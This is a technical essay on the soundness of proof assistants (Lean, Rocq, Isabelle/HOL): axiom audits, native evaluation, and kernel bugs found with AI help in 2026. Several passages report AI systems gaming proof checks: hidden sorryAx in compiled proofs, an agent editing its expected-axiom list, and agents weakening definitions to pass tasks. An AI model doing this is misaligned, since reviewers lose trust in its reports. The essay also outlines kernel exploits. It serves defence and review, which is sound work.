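An inductive type could bring the problem back by storing types inside its members. The code nrs had posted contained a constructor that takes an arbitrary type B from `Type`. Carneiro replied that the new type had to move up to `Type 1`, and he proved in Lean that no type in `Type` could be equivalent to it. His proof assigns a different member of the new type to each size, finite or infinite, that a type in `Type` can have. There are more of these sizes than there are members in any one type in `Type`.

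The kernel therefore compares the universe level of everything a constructor stores with the type's own level. Inductive propositions are exempt, because Lean generally does not let anyone recover stored data from a proof. Rocq usually infers the levels. It keeps a graph of which universes must lie below which others, and reports a "universe inconsistency" when it finds a cycle.

### New types in higher-order logic

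The HOL systems have no built-in inductive types. An author makes a new type by picking out part of an existing one. For the natural numbers, the author starts with a built-in infinite type that has a zero and a successor function, and takes the smallest subset that contains zero and is closed under successor. The author then defines the new type by asserting that a one-to-one function maps it onto this subset.

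Every type in higher-order logic has at least one member, so the system requires a proof that the subset defining a new type is not empty. If the subset were empty, the new type would still have a member, and the one-to-one function from the type into the subset would map it to a member of the empty subset, which is a contradiction.

There is no equation between the new type and its subset, so plain unfolding is impossible. Kunčar and Popescu translate the statements instead. "Every natural number has property P" becomes "every member of the infinite type that lies in the subset has property P", with P translated in the same way. The proof that the subset is non-empty is needed here too, to guarantee that a variable has a possible value. They used this method to prove that any mixture of constant and type definitions is conservative over the basic logic.

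The result does not extend to developments with further axioms. Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's lead developer, gave a counterexample using the axiom that no type has exactly three members. This axiom is consistent with the basic logic, since every finite type built from truth values and functions has a power of two as its size. But once the axiom is added, defining a type with the members 0, 1 and 2 produces a contradiction. Wenzel concluded that type definitions should count as axioms. Kunčar and Popescu answer that the added axiom is at fault, which seems reasonable for ordinary use of the system. But a reviewer who has accepted an extra axiom as consistent cannot assume that later definitions are safe.

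### Isabelle's overloaded definitions

Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle, lets an author give one constant different definitions for different types. The plus sign, for instance, can have one definition for natural numbers and another for integers. An author can also declare a constant, use it in other definitions, and define it later. This allows general constructions, such as polynomials over any ring, without first listing the rings, but it also makes circular definitions harder to detect.

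Wenzel worked out conditions for safe overloading in 1997, but Isabelle did not enforce them for years. Kunčar and Popescu describe a contradiction that Steven Obua found in Isabelle2005. A truth-valued constant c was defined separately for lists and pairs. Its value on a list was the negation of its value on the pair (tail, head), and its value on such a pair was its value on the list with that head and tail. For a one-item list [x], the definitions give c [x] = ¬c([], x) = ¬c [x].

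Wenzel added a check to the kernel in Isabelle2007. It followed dependencies from one constant to another but missed those that run through types. In 2014 Kunčar and Popescu found a proof of `False` that used the gap:

1. Declare a truth value c without defining it.
2. Define a type T whose members are True and c.
3. Define c as the statement that T does not have exactly one member.

If c is true, T has one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. An unrelated error in the termination checker also led to a contradiction, without using types. Makarius Wenzel remarked on Isabelle's mailing list that users of other systems routinely discussed real logical breakdowns without much excitement.

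Kunčar and Popescu proved that two conditions are enough for consistency. First, no two definitions of a constant may apply to the same type. Second, no chain in which the definition of each constant or type depends on the next may go on forever, whatever concrete types replace the type variables. The example above breaks the second condition because the definition of T depends on c and the definition of c depends on T.

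Their proof builds a model along these arrows. Each constant or type gets its meaning only after everything it depends on has one, which is possible because every path ends. The usual models of higher-order logic interpret a constant uniformly for all types, which does not suit overloading, because a constant's definitions at different types may have nothing in common. The new model therefore interprets each constant separately at each concrete type. Isabelle2016 included the corrected check.

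Johannes Åman Pohjola and Arve Gengelbach then verified the consistency result by machine in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020). They had to correct some mistakes in the original argument, which Gengelbach and Weber call fixable in *Proof-Theoretic Conservative Extension of HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020). The same paper extends the conservativity theorem from the basic logic to any theory built from definitions of this kind. A constant may already be in use before it is defined, in which case the defining equation c = t is a statement in the old language that the old theory usually cannot prove. The theorem therefore covers only statements that do not depend on the newly defined symbol.

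### Safe definitions that mislead

Conservativity protects the logic and leaves the meaning of new names unprotected, because it concerns only statements in which those names do not occur. Paulson gives the example of a formal proof that all widgets are stable. It is worth little if there are no widgets, or if the definition of "stable" applies to everything. Lean accepts the following structure:

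```lean
structure Widget where
  mass : Nat
  light : mass < 10
  heavy : 20 < mass

theorem any_claim (w : Widget) (Q : Prop) : Q :=
  absurd (Nat.lt_trans w.heavy w.light) (by decide)
```

No number is both below 10 and above 20, so `Widget` has no members, and every theorem about all widgets is vacuously true. An author could make this mistake by reversing one inequality in a long list of conditions. Isabelle would reject these conditions as a type definition, because it requires a proof that a new type is non-empty, but it would accept them as a predicate on numbers. A structure that has members can still mislead if one of its fields assumes the hard part of a theorem.

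Default values can give a reasonable definition an absurd result at an edge case. An author might define the largest gap between consecutive primes as the supremum of all such gaps. These gaps have no upper bound, and Mathlib sets the supremum of an unbounded set of natural numbers to 0, so Lean would accept a proof that the largest prime gap is less than 1. Definitions of programs have a similar problem. If an author tries to replace item 99 of a two-item array, Lean returns the original array.

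Notation and type-class instances can change what later text means. A type class is an interface, such as "types with an order relation", and an instance tells Lean which relation to use for a particular type. Lean normally tries the most recent instance first:

```lean
instance myLE : LE Nat := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩

theorem surprise : (100 : Nat) ≤ 3 := trivial
```

The first line defines a relation that holds between any two numbers and makes `≤` mean that relation for natural numbers in the text that follows. The theorem is true of this relation. Theorems that Lean accepted earlier still refer to the usual order, so the addition is conservative and causes no contradiction. But Lean prints both relations as `≤`, so a reader who sees only `100 ≤ 3`, or a less obvious statement of the same kind, cannot tell which relation it refers to.

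Freek Wiedijk studied a related weakness in how proof assistants print formulas. According to Kubota, he called a system Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed. Lean fails this test on the file above. If someone copies the printed statement of an old theorem about `≤` to the end of the file, Lean parses it as a statement about the new relation.

The instance may also be in another file. According to Lean's manual, the check marks in Lean's editor show that Lean accepted a statement under the notation and instances of the current file and everything it imports. Even rechecking the stored proofs in the kernel with a separate tool relies on the assumption that the imported libraries do not use Lean's extensibility to change how the theorem statement reads. If AI agents wrote those libraries, a reviewer has to check the libraries' notation and instances as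 well as their definitions.

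## Tracing the assumptions behind a theorem

A theorem usually depends on only part of the development that contains it, so a false axiom elsewhere does not affect its proof. An axiom audit lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. The audit takes one line of code and no knowledge of the mathematics, so a reviewer can run it on thousands of AI-written theorems.

### How an axiom audit works

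The audit looks up the theorem in the environment and collects every name in its statement or proof term. It then looks up each of those names, goes through their types and values in the same way, and continues until it finds no new names. It visits each declaration only once and lists every axiom it reaches. The reviewer compares this list with the allowed axioms, which in most Lean projects are just the three standard ones.

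The following example uses the function `double`, which sends n to n + n:

```lean
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := sorry

theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, double n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, double_eq n⟩

#print axioms double_even
-- 'double_even' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The second theorem says that `double n` is even. Its proof takes n as the value of k and cites the first theorem, so it looks complete by itself. The audit proceeds as follows:

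1. The statement of `double_even` mentions `double`, multiplication, equality and "there exists". The proof also mentions `double_eq`.
2. The definition of `double` mentions addition. None of these notions leads to an axiom.
3. The proof of `double_eq` mentions `sorryAx`, which goes on the list.
4. No new names remain, so Lean prints the list.

The theorem is true even though `sorryAx` is on the list, which covers only the axioms used in this proof. If the author replaces `sorry` with `(Nat.two_mul n).symm`, which uses the library theorem that 2n = n + n, `sorryAx` disappears from the list and the statement of `double_even` doesn't change.

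The audit has to cover the statement as well as the proof, because definitions can also contain `sorry`. If `double` were defined as `sorry`, every theorem about it would depend on `sorryAx`, even one with a finished proof. Lean also uses `sorryAx` to fill in a proof that contains an error.

### The commands in Rocq and Isabelle

In Rocq, the command `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms, parameters and variables a theorem depends on, and prints "Closed under the global context" if it finds no dependencies, according to the manual's chapter *vernacular commands*. It also reports declarations that Rocq accepted with the termination, positivity or universe check turned off. Rocq normally keeps finished proofs opaque, so the code that collects assumptions bypasses the opacity to find axioms that occur only inside them, as Rocq's *Module Assumptions* explains.

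*ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent system that writes Rocq proofs about the timing of real-time software. The paper warns that an agent might add an unproved axiom, weaken a definition or change the theorem, and that the file could still compile. `Print Assumptions` would reveal the axiom but not the other two changes. The system therefore keeps the libraries in read-only storage and checks that the lemma is unchanged.

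Isabelle keeps an internal record of how it derived each theorem, but normally not a proof term that a reviewer could search. The record includes oracles, which are functions that create theorems without proof, for example from the output of an external program. Isabelle's own `sorry` works through an oracle, so it marks every theorem that depends on it. The command `thm_oracles`, added in August 2019, displays all the oracles behind a theorem. The manual text in *added command 'thm_oracles'* (2019) specifies that the record includes implicit reasoning about type classes. Makarius Wenzel (2019) told Isabelle's developers that, after two decades, the kernel could officially be said to track oracles, with a slowdown of 2 to 10%. The command does not list ordinary axioms, so a reviewer has to look for those separately.

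### An audit of every compiled proof

Many tests of AI provers count a proof as correct if it compiles and a scan finds no `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked how well this rule works. They mainly studied a tree search in which a language model proposes plans and proofs, and the number of proofs that compile helps decide which plan to develop next. They compared this search with sampling whole proofs directly, using three prover models and four benchmarks in mathematics and physics. For every proof that compiled, they added `#print axioms`, recompiled the file, and discarded the proof if it depended on `sorryAx`.

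All the discarded proofs came from one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on one benchmark, PutnamBench, which has 659 problems from a university mathematics competition:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

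Many of the suspicious proofs used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. The model's developers had already reported that in Lean 4.9.0 the tactic could leave `sorryAx` in a proof without an explicit `sorry` declaration. Vamshi and Yang found that the same pattern still worked in Lean 4.15.0. They also removed the suspicious construction from each proof that contained one and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

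*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs "from one model-benchmark setting", the same numbers as in the last row of the table. The audit rejected no proofs from the other two models, so this result is a poor guide to how often AI provers in general produce such proofs. It is also not evidence that tree search makes the problem worse, because at 128 attempts the audit removed about the same share of solutions from whole-proof sampling (8 of 18). Tree search solved about two and a half times as many problems as sampling both before and after the audit. But anyone who relied on compilation and the `sorry` scan would have credited this model with 44 solutions instead of 25.

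### Allowed lists and regression tests

A list of axioms is useful only if someone compares it with what the project permits. The checker in the AXLE service does this automatically. Its documentation, Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, describes options for accepting more than the standard three axioms. A user can name helper lemmas that may remain unproved, but the checker will then also ignore forbidden axioms inside them. A user can also permit axioms whose names fit a pattern. Axiom Math advises against this for untrusted code, because an adversary could give a false axiom a matching name. If the task itself supplies an axiom, a safer option is to have the checker require the submission's version to match it in both name and type.

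AXLE's checker relies on the Lean environment behaving correctly. According to its documentation, clever metaprograms could make an invalid proof appear valid. For code that may be malicious, the documentation recommends slower tools that run the proof in isolation. One such tool, comparator, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

A project can also store the expected list next to the theorem. Lean's `#guard_msgs` command compares a message with the text in the comment above it and reports an error if they differ:

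```lean
/-- info: 'main_result' depends on axioms:
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms main_result
```

If someone later puts `sorry` into a lemma that `main_result` depends on, the message changes and the build fails, even if nobody has edited the file containing `main_result`. Programmers call this kind of check a regression test. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* applies it to all 56 declarations in a development about games in which players benefit from cooperating, and none depends on `sorry` or a custom axiom.

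This test works well against accidents, but an agent that can edit the file can also edit the expected message, as an agent in the MIP∗ = RE project did with its list of expected axioms. The expected lists should therefore be in a file that agents cannot edit.

### Native evaluation

Some theorems are easiest to prove by running a program. For example, to prove that a large number is not divisible by any number in a long list, an author can use a procedure that tests every case and returns true or false. Lean's `decide` tactic evaluates the procedure step by step from its logical definition, and the kernel checks the result, which can be slow. The `native_decide` tactic instead uses native evaluation, which means that it compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer if it is `true`.

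Native evaluation is faster but enlarges the trusted base. The theorem now depends on Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel, and on any substitute code that the program uses. Lean lets authors attach a fast implementation to a function with the attributes `implemented_by` and `extern`. The kernel uses the function's logical definition, while the compiled program uses the substitute. If the two disagree on any input, native evaluation may prove a false statement. Any library can add such a substitute, so *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) describes this as trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler".

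Some uses of compiled code carry less risk than others. For example, the tactic `bv_decide` proves statements about binary numbers of fixed length. It gets a certificate from an external solver and runs compiled Lean code to check it, so a mistake by the solver is harmless if the checking code is correct. The Lean Language Reference describes honest tactics of this kind as generally trustworthy, because the additional code they rely on is fixed and vetted.

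Lean used to record native evaluation through an axiom called `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which allowed the kernel to call the compiler and accept its answer. The audit listed this axiom and a second one, `Lean.trustCompiler`, whatever the computation was, so a reviewer could tell that a proof trusted the compiler but not what the compiler had computed. External checkers could not recheck these proofs because they had no access to the compiler.

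Lean's release notes describe a bug that, for a time, made the audit miss axioms mentioned only by other axioms. The audit could therefore omit `Lean.trustCompiler` from the list of axioms for a theorem proved by `native_decide`. A script that searched only for that name would then have accepted the theorem.

*Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a different design in February 2026. The tactic now runs the computation itself and, if the answer is `true`, adds an axiom asserting that this particular computation equals `true`. In Breitner's example, `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` replaced the two old entries. The new name includes the names of the theorem and the tactic, and an author can click on it in the editor to reach the line responsible. The change arrived with Lean 4.29.0 on March 27 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.29.0*, 2026), and version 4.35.0 removed the `Lean.trustCompiler`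 machinery.

A theorem that uses three native computations now has three separate axioms, and a reviewer can read what each one asserts. The kernel no longer has to call the compiler, so a checker that lacks a compiler can verify the rest of the proof and treat the computed results as assumptions. But the trusted base is as large as before. Someone who doesn't want to trust the compiler has to establish the result another way, for example by having the kernel evaluate the same computation or by proving the result from general theorems.

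### The Trail of Bits "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that received the editor's usual check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that it exploited a disagreement of the kind described above, between the logical definition and the compiled version of a function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely high position, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire string.

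Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the piece was empty, while native evaluation could prove that it contained text, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction.

The failure was in the compiled implementation of the string function, which becomes part of the trusted base only when a proof uses native evaluation. The company stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel. The kernel accepted the false result because an axiom asserted it. `#print axioms` listed that axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, after the standard three. A checker that allows only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof, but a project that permits every axiom with `_native` in its name would have accepted it.

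The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and a second fix removed the disagreement itself five days after the report. Trail of Bits found the fault while testing a new code review method with the AI model GPT-5.6. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof could conceivably find similar faults, so there is good reason to forbid native evaluation by default in unreviewed work.

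### Assumptions that are not axioms

Besides hypotheses, an axiom audit also leaves out unproved results that an author stores as fields of a structure. In the file below, three theorems use Goldbach's conjecture to show that a particular large number is the sum of two primes:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
def TwoPrimes (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n
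def Goldbach : Prop := ∀ k : Nat, TwoPrimes (2 * k + 4)

-- as an axiom
axiom goldbach : Goldbach
theorem big_a : TwoPrimes (2 * 10^50 + 4) := goldbach (10^50)

-- as a hypothesis
theorem big_b (h : Goldbach) : TwoPrimes (2 * 10^50 + 4) :=
  h (10^50)

-- as a field of a structure
structure PrimeTheory where
  goldbach : Goldbach
theorem big_c (T : PrimeTheory) : TwoPrimes (2 * 10^50 + 4) :=
  T.goldbach (10^50)

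#print axioms big_a -- 'big_a' depends on axioms: [goldbach]
#print axioms big_b -- 'big_b' does not depend on any axioms
#print axioms big_c -- 'big_c' does not depend on any axioms
```

All three proofs depend on the same unproved conjecture, but the audit lists it only for `big_a`. Anyone who applies `big_c` must supply a member of `PrimeTheory`, and constructing one requires a proof of the conjecture. The audit's output is correct, because the other two theorems are proved as conditional statements, but an empty list does not mean that a theorem's conclusion holds unconditionally.

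An audit will list `sorryAx` for any later theorem that applies `big_c` to a `PrimeTheory` constructed with `sorry`. But if nobody constructs a `PrimeTheory`, the development can remain free of unwanted axioms even though its main result depends on an open problem.

The hypothesis is easy to see in `big_b` because the theorem fits on one line. But an author can also declare hypotheses once with the `variable` command, hundreds of lines above the theorem that uses them, or put them in a type class that Lean supplies automatically. In Rocq, `Print Assumptions` lists a section's variables while the section is open, but when the section closes they become ordinary hypotheses and are no longer listed. Liu and colleagues report that a single lemma about real-time scheduling, with its definitions, variables and assumptions, often takes several hundred lines.

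No simple rule can separate unproved results from legitimate conditions, because both can appear as fields of a structure that a theorem takes as an argument. A theorem about groups takes a structure whose fields assume the group laws, and nobody would call those laws a gap in the proof. Whether an assumption is a gap depends on what the author claims to have proved, which the formal statement does not record. A reviewer therefore has to print the full statement of the main theorem, open every structure and type class it mentions, and decide whether each condition belongs there.

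The game-theory formalization makes this easier by putting its one outside assumption in a type class named `TrustedOracle`. The assumption is that an external service truthfully reports what each player intends to do. Lean could not prove this claim about the world, and none of the 56 axiom lists includes it. The paper gives one example that satisfies the condition and one that does not, which shows that the condition can be met but is not automatically true. Users still have to judge whether a real service meets it.

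An author can also hide an assumption inside a definition by weakening a notion until the theorem becomes easy. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of AI research agents that used a shortcut in a definition, instead of a real proof, to pass 34 of 71 Lean tasks. An axiom audit does not detect this either, because the shortcut changes what the theorem states and adds no axiom.

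## What a kernel checks and how kernels have failed

An axiom audit is reliable only if the kernel checked every proof correctly. If the kernel has a bug, someone may be able to prove `False` without adding an axiom, and the audit will show nothing unusual. In 2026, people found such proofs in Lean and Rocq with the help of AI models.

### A small proof, step by step

The file below defines a type with two members, a function that swaps them, and a theorem about the function:

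```lean
inductive Coin where
  | heads
  | tails

def turn : Coin → Coin
  | .heads => .tails
  | .tails => .heads

theorem turn_twice : turn (turn Coin.heads) = Coin.heads :=
  Eq.refl Coin.heads
```

The kernel handles the inductive type first. It checks that each constructor returns a `Coin`, that the type is strictly positive, and that its universe level is high enough for any data the constructors store, though `heads` and `tails` store none. It then generates the recursor, which builds a function on `Coin` from one value for heads and one for tails. The recursor returns the first value when applied to `heads` and the second when applied to `tails`.

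The elaborator has already rewritten `turn` in terms of this recursor. The kernel infers the type of the rewritten function, finds that it is `Coin → Coin` as stated, and adds the definition to the environment. The theorem takes four steps:

1. The kernel checks that the statement is a proposition. Lean defines equality for types in any universe, so the core term includes a universe level, which is 1 in this case and stands for `Type`. The kernel confirms that `Coin` belongs to that universe and that both sides of the equation are members of `Coin`.
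2. It infers the type of the proof term. Wherever a function meets an argument, the kernel checks that the argument has the type the function expects. `Eq.refl` takes any object a and returns a proof of a = a, so `Eq.refl Coin.heads` is a proof of `heads = heads`.
3. It compares `heads = heads` with the stated `turn (turn heads) = heads`. The right-hand sides are identical. On the left, the kernel unfolds `turn` and applies the recursor, which turns `turn heads` into `tails` and then `turn tails` into `heads`. The two propositions are therefore equal by computation.
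4. It adds `turn_twice` to the environment.

If the theorem had been `turn heads = heads`, the kernel would have ended up comparing `tails` with `heads`. These are different constructors, so it would have rejected the proof.

Deciding equality by computation is the hardest of these jobs. Besides unfolding definitions, Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. It has built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, so it doesn't have to write 10^50 as a chain of successors, and it stores the results of earlier comparisons to avoid repeating them. Each shortcut saves time but adds code that has to be correct. The kernel also stops with an error if a computation nests too deeply. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the limit used to vary between platforms and builds, so users could not reliably reproduce the error. It now depends only on a setting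 that authors can raise.

The kernel also has to compare universe levels, which can contain variables. For example, it may have to determine whether `max u v` and `max v u` are equal for every choice of `u` and `v`. The lowest universe, `Prop`, has special rules, including the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal, so the kernel has to detect when a level containing variables could be the level of `Prop`.

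### Flaws in the logic and mistakes in the code

A kernel may accept a proof of `False` because the rules it implements allow one. As with an inconsistent axiom, even a perfectly written kernel would accept the proof, and so would every other checker for the same rules. The developers have to change the rules, which can break proofs that had nothing to do with the contradiction. In other cases the rules are sound but the program does not follow them, so the developers only have to correct the program.

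Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, the developers' own list of serious bugs since version 8.0, includes two cases in which axioms conflicted with rules of the system. In 2002 the library for real numbers gained axioms that turned out to contradict a rule of the logic. The rule allowed the definition of a type in the universe `Set` to refer to all types in `Set`, and the developers dropped it in October 2004. The termination checker also conflicted with propositional extensionality for 17 years, until the developers made the termination rule stricter in 2014. During those years, a library that assumed propositional extensionality was inconsistent. The developers describe this conflict as "not a bug per se but an incompatibility discovered late".

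A consistency proof such as Carneiro's for Lean protects only against flaws in the logic, because a kernel that implements the logic incorrectly can still accept a proof of `False`.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that repeating a certain procedure on any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. The procedure halves an even number and replaces an odd number N with 3N + 1. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

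On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository with an apparent disproof that he had produced with AI assistance (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). The proof contained no `sorry` and needed no extra axiom. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a small proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers as issue 14576. The disproof did not depend on the arithmetic of the Collatz procedure, since a proof of `False` would have proved the conjecture just as easily. The developers proposed a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out with the fix the same day.

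The mistake was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. Here is a harmless type of this kind, in which a node holds another tree with a number attached:

```lean
structure Tagged (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  item : α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged Tree 5 → Tree
```

To check `Tree`, the kernel makes a temporary copy of `Tagged` with `item : Tree` instead of `item : α`. It checks the copy and `Tree` together as ordinary inductive types. No field of `Tagged` mentions `n`, so the 5 does not occur in the copy. Because the kernel checked only the copy, it never checked the 5.

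In this file the omission is harmless, because `Tagged` requires a number and 5 is one. But the kernel would also have missed an ill-typed expression in the same position, meaning one that breaks the rules for matching functions with arguments. Kumar's proof used such an expression to derive `False`. De Moura stresses that Lean's theory does not have this flaw, because its rules require the kernel to check the argument.

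Ordinary Lean code cannot trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the argument and reports an error. Triggering it requires a metaprogram that sends the declaration directly to the kernel. The kernel accepted the declaration through its normal route at the strictest setting, with no checks turned off. VulnCheck's security record, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists all earlier versions of Lean 4 as affected.

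Nanoda did check the argument, but its older version had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda did not verify that the expression named the right structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had received a fix a week before Gopinathan's report. Lean's kernel never inspected the expression in Kumar's proof, and the older version of nanoda wrongly accepted it.

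Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesizes that the two bugs were found so close together because models strong enough to find the Lean bug had become available.

An audit could detect the Trail of Bits "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem because it depended on a native-evaluation axiom. An audit of Kumar's proof would show no such axiom, and according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug worked even against comparator. Exposing it required a corrected kernel, an up-to-date second checker or a person who doubted the result.

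After the fix, Lean's developers also made the kernel verify that arguments in this position behave as parameters. They turned the exploit into a regression test for kernels. Lean's results page, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, lists 19 programs, 15 of which reject the declaration. Lean 4.28.0, an older release kept for comparison, still accepts it.

### Other Lean bugs found with AI help

Lean's developers had fixed a different soundness bug three days before Kumar published his repository. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 contains the fix. Before then, the kernel rejected leftover free variables in definitions and theorems but not in the values of opaque declarations. A free variable stands for an object that one part of a proof introduces, and it has no meaning outside that part.

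A metaprogram can exploit Hulin's bug only if it runs in the same process as the kernel, which gives it access to the kernel's memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down the danger because a malicious metaprogram in that position already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

A reviewer can remove this advantage by exporting the finished declarations to a file and checking them with a fresh kernel, as comparator does. The metaprogram is not running during this check, so an exploit works only if the declarations themselves trigger a bug in the fresh kernel. Kumar's declarations triggered such a bug, but declarations made with Hulin's bug do not.

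Soon after the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. They found further programming mistakes and made six fixes by August 1. The table combines these with the two earlier bugs and gives the developers' assessment of each:

| Fix | Subject of the mistake | Found by | Soundness bug? | Affects comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
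| 14498 | Free variables in opaque values | Hulin | Yes | No |
| 14577 | Unused parameters of nested types | Kumar, Gopinathan | Yes | Yes |
| 14607 | Other free variables | Selsam | Possibly | No |
| 14608 | Universe parameters in recursive definitions | Selsam | Not known to be | – |
| 14609 | Module system | Selsam | Yes | No |
| 14613 | Universe levels that may turn out to be `Prop` | Selsam | Yes | Yes |
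| 14615 | Simplifying universe levels in inductive types | Selsam | No | – |
| 14616 | Clashes with the kernel's internal names for nested types | Selsam | Yes | No |

De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes found with the OpenAI system, and that exploiting any of them takes metaprogramming. The two entries that affect comparator are the serious ones for a reviewer, because a fresh copy of the official kernel would also have accepted the false theorem. Three of the eight fixes directly concern inductive types, which fits Breitner's earlier advice to look for soundness bugs in nested inductive types.

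Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* records another proof of `False` by Selsam, which he generated with an internal OpenAI system. Its only axiom was `propext`, so it would have passed any audit that allows Lean's three standard axioms. A later fix, number 14807, rules out the proof by making the kernel stricter about deciding whether something is a proposition.

### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to find seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. Rocq's kernel, unlike Lean's, checks termination itself, so a bug in that check can let a circular proof through.

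VulnCheck credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding one such mistake, which affected Rocq versions before 9.2.0. A recursive function can pass itself as an argument to a second recursive function, which then calls it. The termination checker missed these indirect calls. If the second function was an ordinary definition instead, the checker could unfold it and find the call.

Two further security records concern the same checker. The proof of `False` in OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) requires no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and `Print Assumptions` lists no assumptions for it. Coq 8.20 introduced the bug, and Rocq 9.2.0 fixed it. The bug in OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) still affected version 9.2.0 when OSV published the record in August. In this case, the checker relied on information about a type's recursive structure that a rewriting step had made incorrect.

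### Accidental and deliberate exploits

An honest author writing ordinary Lean code was very unlikely to run into any of the 2026 bugs, because the elaborator would not produce the ill-formed declarations needed to trigger them. A metaprogram written in good faith could produce such a declaration by mistake, but deriving a false theorem from it would normally take further work aimed at reaching a contradiction.

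Honest users could still be harmed by someone else's code. VulnCheck notes that building a project or importing a malicious library is enough to run the metaprogram. An author who then cites a theorem from that library may rely on a false result. A reviewer may also accept a false result in an AI-written development because it compiles and its axiom list looks right.

In Rocq the distinction is less clear. A person could in principle write the problematic recursive functions in ordinary source code, so a rule against plugins would not protect against them. The known contradictions still depend on unusual constructions, such as a type that is equal to its own negation. A person is unlikely to write that by accident in a proof about something else, but an AI system that tries thousands of unusual constructions might.

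### Soundness bugs before AI searches

The Coq developers' list of bugs covers versions up to 8.20, from 2024, and has 49 entries for fixed bugs and six for unfixed ones. The largest group, with 19 entries, concerns deciding equality by computation. Coq has two fast evaluators for this purpose in addition to its basic one, and many of the bugs were in the fast ones. A separate checker, coqchk, doesn't use the fast evaluators and was unaffected by most of these bugs.

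Some mistakes were ordinary programming errors, of the sort that occur in any large program, and no mathematical study of the logic would have revealed them. One evaluator could confuse constructors in a type with more than 256 of them. Another translated the Greek letter `α` and the name `__U03b1_` into the same identifier, which made it possible to equate `True` with `False`.

Each entry also gives the estimated risk that someone will trigger the bug by chance. Many of these risks are low because the exploit needs a plugin or a carefully built file, but some bugs could affect honest users. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, multiplication of large numbers gave wrong results on 32-bit machines, and the developers rated the risk as critical. Enrico Tassi found another bug by running coqchk on Mathematical Components, a large library. Coq had been leaving some universe constraints out of its compiled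 files, and according to Coq's list, a user could have exploited this by mistake.

Bugs could also survive for years. The developers traced one error in the universe checks to a change made in May 2006 and fixed the error in August 2019, with a follow-up that November. They rated the chance of triggering it by accident as moderate. People often found such errors while investigating an ordinary bug report.

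Obua found a contradiction in Isabelle in 2005, and Kunčar and Popescu found another in 2014. Circular definitions caused both. When Matthias Schmalz asked on Isabelle's mailing list in 2012 about evidence that soundness guarantees matter in practice, Lawrence Paulson replied, "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs". He said he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

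Mark Adams, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Zero, agreed that users had more important worries but thought the reply too relaxed. He wrote that most or perhaps all HOL systems had at some point made mistakes in tricky operations such as substitution. He also listed ways to bypass a correct kernel, such as overwriting the program's list of axioms, and ways to make a printed theorem mislead the reader. He could prove `False` in HOL Light in about five lines of code without leaving a trace in the system's state. Adams expected that companies would one day outsource proofs to contractors, some of whom would exploit such weaknesses. He paid $100 for each new weakness that anyone found in HOL Zero.

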